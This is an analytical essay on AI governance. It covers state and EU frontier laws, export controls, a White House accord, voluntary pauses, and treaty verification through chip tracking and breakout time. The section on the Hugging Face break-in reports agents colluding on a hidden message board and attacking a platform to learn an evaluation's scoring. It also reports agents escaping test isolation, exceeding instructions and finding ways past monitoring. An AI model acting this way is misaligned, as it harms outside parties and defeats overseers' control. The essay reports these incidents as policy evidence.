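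The worry about power is harder to answer. As a given AI capability gets cheaper, anyone trying to contain it has to monitor more people and computers, so Toner expects permanent restrictions to become both invasive and ineffective. MIRI replies that wide access wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly. A world with several competing developers could still have extreme economic inequality, and people seeking to seize power could still use methods such as extortion. MIRI considers the overall effect unclear. Open weights wouldn't make people equal either, since large companies could still run far more copies of a model. But open weights do give users independence, because the developer can't withdraw the model or change how it behaves.

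The effects of restricting access depend heavily on who controls it and how long the restriction lasts. MIRI researchers worry more about lock-in when one country is in charge, but rate the risk no higher under an international halt than under light regulation. A company that has to share a new ability after a year has much less opportunity to abuse it than one that can keep it indefinitely, and a year might be enough time to fix a great deal of software.

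## Whether laws and company commitments work

Restricting access depends on companies holding models back, and preparing for wide access depends on measures such as governments making DNA suppliers screen their orders. The common question of whether "governance works" covers several different things.

### Five steps from a danger to a result

A rule reduces a danger only if several steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice the danger, and somebody with authority has to decide to act. Officials then have to write a workable rule and enforce it. Finally, the outcome has to differ from what would have happened without the rule.

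Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about every step and still expect most rules to fail. The weakest step also matters most. If four steps have a 90% chance and enforcement has 30%, the total is about 20%. Doubling the chance of enforcement doubles the total, while making one of the other steps certain raises it only to 22%. (Real steps aren't independent, and legislators can amend a rule that fails.)

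Optimists and pessimists about AI governance often focus on different steps in the process. An optimist may focus on the decision to act, and expect politicians to respond once voters are frightened. A pessimist may agree but expect the law to be badly written, or the agency to have nobody who can tell whether a company is obeying it. They could agree on the probability of every step and still describe the prospects for governance in opposite ways.

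People assessing a rule can easily overlook what would have happened without it. If a company already publishes a safety plan, a law requiring it to publish one changes little, even if the company complies fully.

### State and European laws

Several laws and one voluntary agreement now apply to the developers of the most capable models, or soon will.

| Measure | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
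| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| European Union's AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
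| White House accord | First deadlines in December 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor, both voluntarily |

State legislatures have been fairly quick, but stricter duties take longer to arrive. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the first mandatory audit would come too late to affect how a company built that AI researcher.

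The European Union was much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models more than five years after its proposal. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Part of the reason was that the EU had decided to act but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready.

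All these laws must define who is covered. The New York law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California uses the same figure for its main duties. California also applies its law only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, below both thresholds, even though it slightly outscored Grok 4. The Commission can designate a model below the AI Act's threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices it.

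Fines differ even more than thresholds. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI and Anthropic average about $50 billion in annualised revenue, so the largest first fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue for a company of that size. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for the same company would be about $1.5 billion.

A small fine may be enough for a law that works mainly through disclosure. Once a company has to publish its safety framework, employees, journalists and investors can compare it with what the company does. California can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework. That makes the law easier to enforce, because officials don't have to decide what safe development requires, but it also gives companies a reason to promise very little.

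### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government can act much faster when it uses a power it already has. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government pulled these models and then restricted OpenAI's too. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

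Anthropic complied with the officials' decision, which is strong evidence against the view that governments can't restrain a leading AI company. But it is poor evidence that governments can write a workable rule. An executive order from the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

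Without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance which models the government will block or how to make a model acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether officials responded to a real danger. A future administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked, or decline to use it against a dangerous model. Taking a model off the market also doesn't necessarily stop the company from using it for research, which is the main worry in a fast takeoff.

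### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't specifically about systems that exceed the best humans.

The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is voluntary but "morally binding", and that it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the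 administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. After meeting the government's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

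Three months from signature to hiring an auditor is fast, and the deadline falls about a year before Illinois can start requiring audits. But a company could meet every December deadline without changing how it trains or uses any model. It can choose how strict an auditor to hire, and it will write the standards itself. Missing a deadline would break a promise to the president, which may worry a company that sells to the government or fears another order like June's, but only if the president cares about the promise. A public auditor's report with a set due date would be much better evidence that the accord has an effect.

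### What followed the break-in at Hugging Face

A warning shot is a harmful AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt governments or companies to act. Some people who doubt that governments will act before a warning shot hope that they will act after one. This hope depends on the incident leading to action and on that action addressing the danger still to come.

The best recent test of laws and company commitments began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called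 the break-in a "warning shot".

OpenAI acted first, by stopping development of its models in July. It resumed after upgrading its security, but in September agents escaped a secure test environment again. Kahn (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. On 25 September OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Hours later, the company paused training for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government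 sites*).

Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that the company now monitors all such runs and all evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

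Governments took longer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A judgment could establish what care a developer owes to outsiders, but courts can take years. Illinois's governor signed the audit law in the same month as the break-in, so legislators had presumably drafted it too early to learn from the attack.

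At the federal level, the accord came about two months after the break-in, and its internal monitoring and outside audits would be sensible responses to the break-in. But three days before Trump published the accord, Condon's report quoted him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump regards fears of AI as overblown, and the break-in, which OpenAI treated as a warning, did little to change his view.

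The record is evidence that incidents lead to action, at least by the company responsible, but much weaker evidence that the action is good policy. OpenAI's first repair failed within about two months, and a better one seems to have needed outsiders with deep access to look for gaps. So far the incident has produced no new statute requiring other companies to learn from OpenAI's mistakes.

This is a somewhat unfair test for two reasons. First, four or five months is a short time for a legislature, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Second, the harm was limited, and a worse incident might have moved more people. But waiting for a worse incident is a risky strategy if incidents get worse quickly. People also tend to fix whatever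 has just gone wrong, and better isolation for test agents would do little about a model that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only once its developers rely on it.

If an incident mainly makes politicians more likely to act, its value depends on what is ready at the time. A legislature could make good use of a few months of public alarm if it already has a tested bill and an agency that knows how to enforce it, but if it starts drafting only when the alarm begins, the alarm may fade before the bill is finished.

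### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also hold back without an incident or a law. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland forecasts that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

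Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one training run, and it is a fair measure of what the company risks. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, losing the full six weeks would halve its lead. Two to three days is the delay to dangerous capabilities. It is short because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep improving algorithms in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have discovered since November.

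The main loss is that the company does six weeks of research without a model it would otherwise have had. If research goes 6% slower without that model, the company loses about 2.5 days of progress over the six weeks (42 days × 0.06). The 6% is invented to match the forecast, and Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. But even if the true slowdown were three times as large, the delay would be about a week.

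The same reasoning applies to the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than one wait because every new generation of models has to wait, but it is limited because research continues meanwhile with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that long.

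Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

The value of a delay also depends on what the company does during it. If the company improves its security enough between November and January to stop thieves from stealing the new model's weights, the delay has done some good, even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Six weeks may well be too short, since Christiano expects such repairs to take months at least. According to Lotz, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it needed to.

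Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the truth and is willing to risk their career.

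Competition limits how much any company will restrain itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They seem to doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. OpenAI's two pauses are consistent with this doubt, since each time the company had an urgent problem to fix and decided for itself when to resume.

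### What follows for strategy

Someone who is confident in governments has good reason to want binding rules early. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. If AI moves quickly and legislatures don't, they need to start work before the danger is obvious. The June episode suggests giving an agency the power to act before it is needed, because officials used an existing power within the month, whereas the AI Act took years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants any power to block models to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor, but still prefers a government with this power to companies that judge their own risks.

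People who doubt governments may choose different strategies depending on where they expect governments to fail. Someone who thinks officials will never understand the technology well enough may prefer to work inside a company. Amodei's argument for this is the "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts talented people, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This could work without any law, though it works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can afford.

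Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Suppose, for example, that the transition to advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance otherwise. If founding a careful company gives it a 50% chance of leading, the overall chance rises from 60% to 70%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and lowers both chances by ten percentage points, the benefit disappears. People who work at such a company need some reason to think their influence on other companies outweighs the pressure they add.

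If the weak steps are writing and enforcing rules, building state capacity should come first. Governments can hire people who understand the models, pay them enough to stay, and give them practice at testing before a law depends on their judgement. An audit requirement is of little use if nobody in the agency can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. However, capacity takes years to build, and a government that waits until it is fully competent may have no rules during a fast takeoff. Governments could instead begin with disclosure, as California did, and use the reports to train the officials who will later enforce stricter duties.

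Other people who doubt officials' competence favour simple bans that are hard to get wrong. Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safety, partly because a cap requires less judgement about what is safe. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes another simple rule, under which a developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

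Even this rule involves some judgement. It covers only models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so somebody has to decide what counts as "substantially". It also needs an exception for emergencies, such as when a new model could stop one that is already causing harm. annawang warns against blocking further training as well as use, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

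Simple bans are easier to write and enforce, but politicians may be less willing to pass them. For example, if a detailed law has a 60% chance of passing, a 40% chance that its rules are workable and a 50% chance of proper enforcement, its overall chance of success is 12%. A simple ban with chances of 20%, 90% and 80%, in the same order, has about a 14% chance of success. If the ban had only a 10% chance of passing, the detailed law would be the better choice. Someone who mainly doubts that politicians will act therefore has little reason to prefer a simple ban.

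A failed rule can also be worse than no rule. In *Pacing the Frontier*, one signatory who supports international action warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." For example, expensive duties can entrench incumbents, who may even welcome them. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Exempting smaller companies reduces this problem but lets a small developer of a dangerous model avoid the rules.

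A weak rule may also block a better one, either because legislators believe they have dealt with the problem or because the rule forbids others to go further. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress passed such a law with weak federal duties, it could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want any federal law on frontier safety to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and neither wants compliance to protect a company from negligence lawsuits.

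Because a law can block better rules, there is reason to look closely at what it prevents as well as what it requires. A modest disclosure law that leaves states and courts free to act does little harm if it fails. Supporting a law with the same duties that also overrides the states and shields companies from lawsuits requires much more confidence in the federal government, because if that law failed, state rules and lawsuits would not be available as alternatives.

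## Whether states can agree on limits and check them

American law can't bind a Chinese company, so limiting the most dangerous AI everywhere requires several governments to act together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates two assumptions behind any such plan: that the United States, China and other countries would agree to a limit (political feasibility), and that each could detect cheating by the others (technical feasibility). The second supports the first, because a government has more reason to sign if it can check that its rival is complying.

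### How inspectors would check a limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody can count operations from outside a building, so inspectors would track chips, measuring each cluster's computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

Inspectors would begin at the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

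Existing chips are harder to track. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. Other countries would compare the register with sales records, satellite images, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.

Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. At first they would work inside the data centres, using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Secure devices on the chips could later replace some of these visits, but according to the proposal, they would probably take two to five years to develop.

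Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is probably the weakest step in checking limits. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might still be unaccounted for.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government deliberately hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than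 these public ones.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country that starts cheating would need to build a dangerous system. Other countries have to detect the cheating and stop it within that time.

By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so 10,000 would take just over a day. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^27 operations when the treaty begins, and the requirement then falls threefold a year, the historical trend they report.

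| Years since the treaty began | Operations needed | Breakout time with 10,000 hidden chips | Breakout time with 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 13 months | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4 months | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 weeks | 5 months |

If finding and stopping a secret project takes six months, 10,000 hidden chips are enough to defeat the treaty after about 20 months, and 1,000 are enough after less than four years. A real cheater would also lose time to failed experiments, but it might save far more time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for further training of older models.

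The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. If a research ban slowed the yearly fall in computing requirements from threefold to about 1.7-fold, 10,000 hidden chips would take twice as long to become a threat. But a single discovery could undo this delay. The transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and a similar discovery on the treaty's first day would cut the breakout time in the example from 3.2 years to about five months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that governments may also want to ban research that makes cheating easier to hide, such as methods for training a model on scattered computers.

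Inspectors would enforce the research ban by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and checking that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

Their treaty works best if governments adopt it before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive. AI was already leading 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, so it may soon be too late for the simpler version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that countries might have to delete such systems, but says others probably couldn't verify that they had. Deletion is harder to verify than the dismantling of a missile because a government could secretly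 keep a copy.

### When racing makes sense

Even if inspections work, governments have to want a limit, and whether they do depends on their beliefs. As an invented example, suppose a government scores winning the race with a superintelligence it controls at 100, both sides stopping at 60, living under a rival's controlled superintelligence at 20, and humanity losing control at 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one government's average score.

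| Chance that the winner keeps control | Government's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stop | 60 | 18 |
| 90% | Race | 90 | 54 |
| 30% | Stop | 60 | 6 |
| 30% | Race | 30 | 18 |

At 90%, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both sides would prefer stopping together (60) to racing each other (54). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to one. At 30%, a government that expects its rival to stop does best by stopping too. But it would still race if it expected the rival to race, so even two frightened governments need inspections to reassure each other that they are stopping.

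Racing may also make loss of control more likely because both sides hurry. If the chance of keeping control is 30% for a lone developer but only 5% in a race, then racing against a determined rival scores 3 and stopping scores 6. Stopping is then the better choice whatever the rival does. This is close to MIRI's assumption that nobody wins a race to superintelligence.

A government would therefore switch from racing to stopping if it believed that the winner probably wouldn't control what it had built. In the example, it would switch once it put the chance of keeping control below 60%, provided that the rival would stop too. Both governments need to believe this, since one that still put the chance at 90% would have reason to cheat. A leader who thought that living under the other country's superintelligence was as bad as extinction would race against a racing rival even with a 5% chance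 of keeping control.

Some people at the companies share part of this worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His company could lose business by slowing down, which makes the warning more credible. But Pachocki was writing about present methods, and a leader could hope better ones will arrive in time.

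China may not see itself as in the same race as the United States. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) caution that American companies often emphasise breakthroughs, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. A government that isn't trying to build superintelligence gives up less by promising not to build it, but it also has less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

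### A long halt or a joint slowdown

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the halt could last for decades, until researchers had a good record of solving alignment problems. The United States and China would each have a veto on the governing council. The treaty's authority could exempt safe projects such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and as a last resort by disrupting the offending project. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

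The halt has to be global because the leaders' advantage is small. In 2025 the authors estimated that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind. They concede that a treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and transparency.

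The AI Futures Project's plan for reaching superintelligence around 2040 involves the same two governments but lets development continue slowly. Supporters of a slowdown hope that AIs somewhat more powerful than today's, kept under human control, could do much of the safety research. They also worry that a decades-long agreement would have more time to break down. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AIs able to help might not be controllable, and that those able to solve the hardest problems might already be too dangerous to build.

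The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends on whether AI can be powerful enough to solve the problem and still be safe to use. Inspections would be harder under a slowdown, because inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, whereas under a halt they would mainly have to check that big data centres are running old models. But both plans need people to count chips and inspect data centres, so governments could start on that before choosing between them.

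Supporters of limits also disagree about how strict to be. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. By Epoch AI's estimates, the higher limit would have allowed Grok 4, while MIRI's would have ruled out even Kimi K2.5, which took far less computation to train. Companies would find the higher limit easier to accept, but it leaves little margin if dangerous systems need less computation than expected.

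### Deterrence through threatened sabotage

Hendrycks set out his plan for deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* examines what such a plan would require. The countries need red lines that they can recognise and have explained to each other. Each must also be able to detect a violation, decide what to do and carry out an attack within the breakout time, which is how long the violating project needs to succeed. If detection takes three months and the other two steps take a month each, the response takes five months, and a project that needs four will succeed before it can be stopped.

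Projects would also have to stay open to rival governments' spies, which conflicts with Christiano's proposal to secure companies' secrets against China. Each act of sabotage may make the next one harder, because the victim learns which weaknesses to repair.

Leaders must also be willing to attack. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme with cyberattacks, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's. Neither target had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do. MIRI therefore rates the risk of war as high under deterrence and low under a halt. Countries could lower the risk by allowing more mutual monitoring, banning data centres in bunkers and submarines, or dismantling some of their chips, and with enough of these measures deterrence would resemble a halt.

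Deterrence could begin without a signed agreement, and a country that fears its rival's progress may try sabotage anyway. But it mainly guards against one country gaining power over another. Two governments that no longer feared each other could still let their companies rush to build an uncontrollable system for profit.

### How much surveillance a training ban needs

*Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hendrycks was calling for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold and voice models. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and would use the pause to make them more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. He had previously favoured narrow technical rules, but said the companies had blocked these for years.

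Hodak replies that enforcing a training ban would require pervasive surveillance, but that depends on how small a training run the ban has to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Governments could inspect that many without watching ordinary people. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough to run 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

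Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a ban on today's largest training runs, but gets stronger as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, even if it were possible. They hope to avoid it by restricting research, but that means monitoring thousands of scientists. Most people would face much less surveillance, but those scientists would lose a good deal of freedom.

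### What earlier bans suggest

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for inspections. Like AI chips, enriched uranium comes from a small number of facilities. Inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The treaty has still been valuable, because a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 40. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, an AI treaty with four such failures would not protect against that.

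The superpowers have also agreed to give up weapons they already had. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire more than 4,000 warheads each, and they allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Both sides kept enough missiles to destroy each other, so a little cheating wouldn't have been decisive. But a small secret AI project might be decisive, especially in a fast takeoff.

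The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspections can reach private industry. Its members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The convention also lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and Scher and colleagues copied this rule.

The record on biological weapons is more worrying. The 1972 convention banned them but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also work on weapons, just as a data centre that runs a chatbot may be able to train a dangerous model. Large AI clusters are easier to find than laboratories, but small ones may not be.

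Human cloning is a more hopeful precedent, because many countries banned it before anyone could do it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. However, cloning people offers little profit and no military advantage, so governments gave up almost nothing. A taboo also may not stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement that it was too early to try.

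*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that most of the banned technologies in these comparisons had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful right up to the point where development has to stop. The precedents are therefore better evidence that inspectors could check compliance than that governments would give up something so valuable.

### Signals from Beijing and Washington

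Official interest in AI safety grew in autumn 2026. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers warn about. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

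On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may reflect the journal's view rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

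Three days later, Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's own short record of the meeting adds little.

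Trump's opposition to global rules doesn't rule out an agreement between the two countries, and MIRI's treaty would start with such a deal. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is easy to make and almost impossible to check, and it would not limit training. The United States was also tightening its controls on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect to strain relations.

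Neither government has yet publicly accepted a limit that would slow its own companies. It would be much better evidence that they are serious if they exchanged lists of their largest data centres and then allowed a few trial inspections. These steps would not commit either side to a halt, and outsiders already know where many of these sites are.

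## How the assumptions combine into a strategy

Whether a government should seek a halt depends on other assumptions as well as on whether inspectors could verify it. A halt that worked perfectly might still be a mistake if transformative AI were decades away and easy to control. Racing might be the least bad choice if AI were coming soon, the winner could control it, and the rival refused all inspections. A 2024 analysis by Martin and co-authors examines how such assumptions combine and compares three strategies, Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. These correspond roughly to cooperative regulation, a national or allied race, and an international halt.

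### Alignment difficulty as a fifth assumption

Whether a race is worth winning depends on whether the winner can control what it has built, so a strategy needs an assumption about alignment difficulty as well as the four about timelines, trajectory, access and governance.

Martin and co-authors use a scale of alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, present techniques, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, are enough to make transformative AI do what its developers intend. At levels 4 to 7, developers also need methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal states or using AI to help people supervise stronger AI. At levels 8 to 10, they need fundamentally new approaches, or the problem has no solution.

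The level also affects how useful extra time is. At level 2, a five-year delay would do little to prevent loss of control, though it might help with misuse. At level 6, five years might be enough to make the experimental methods work. At level 10, no amount of research helps, so a halt would have to be permanent.

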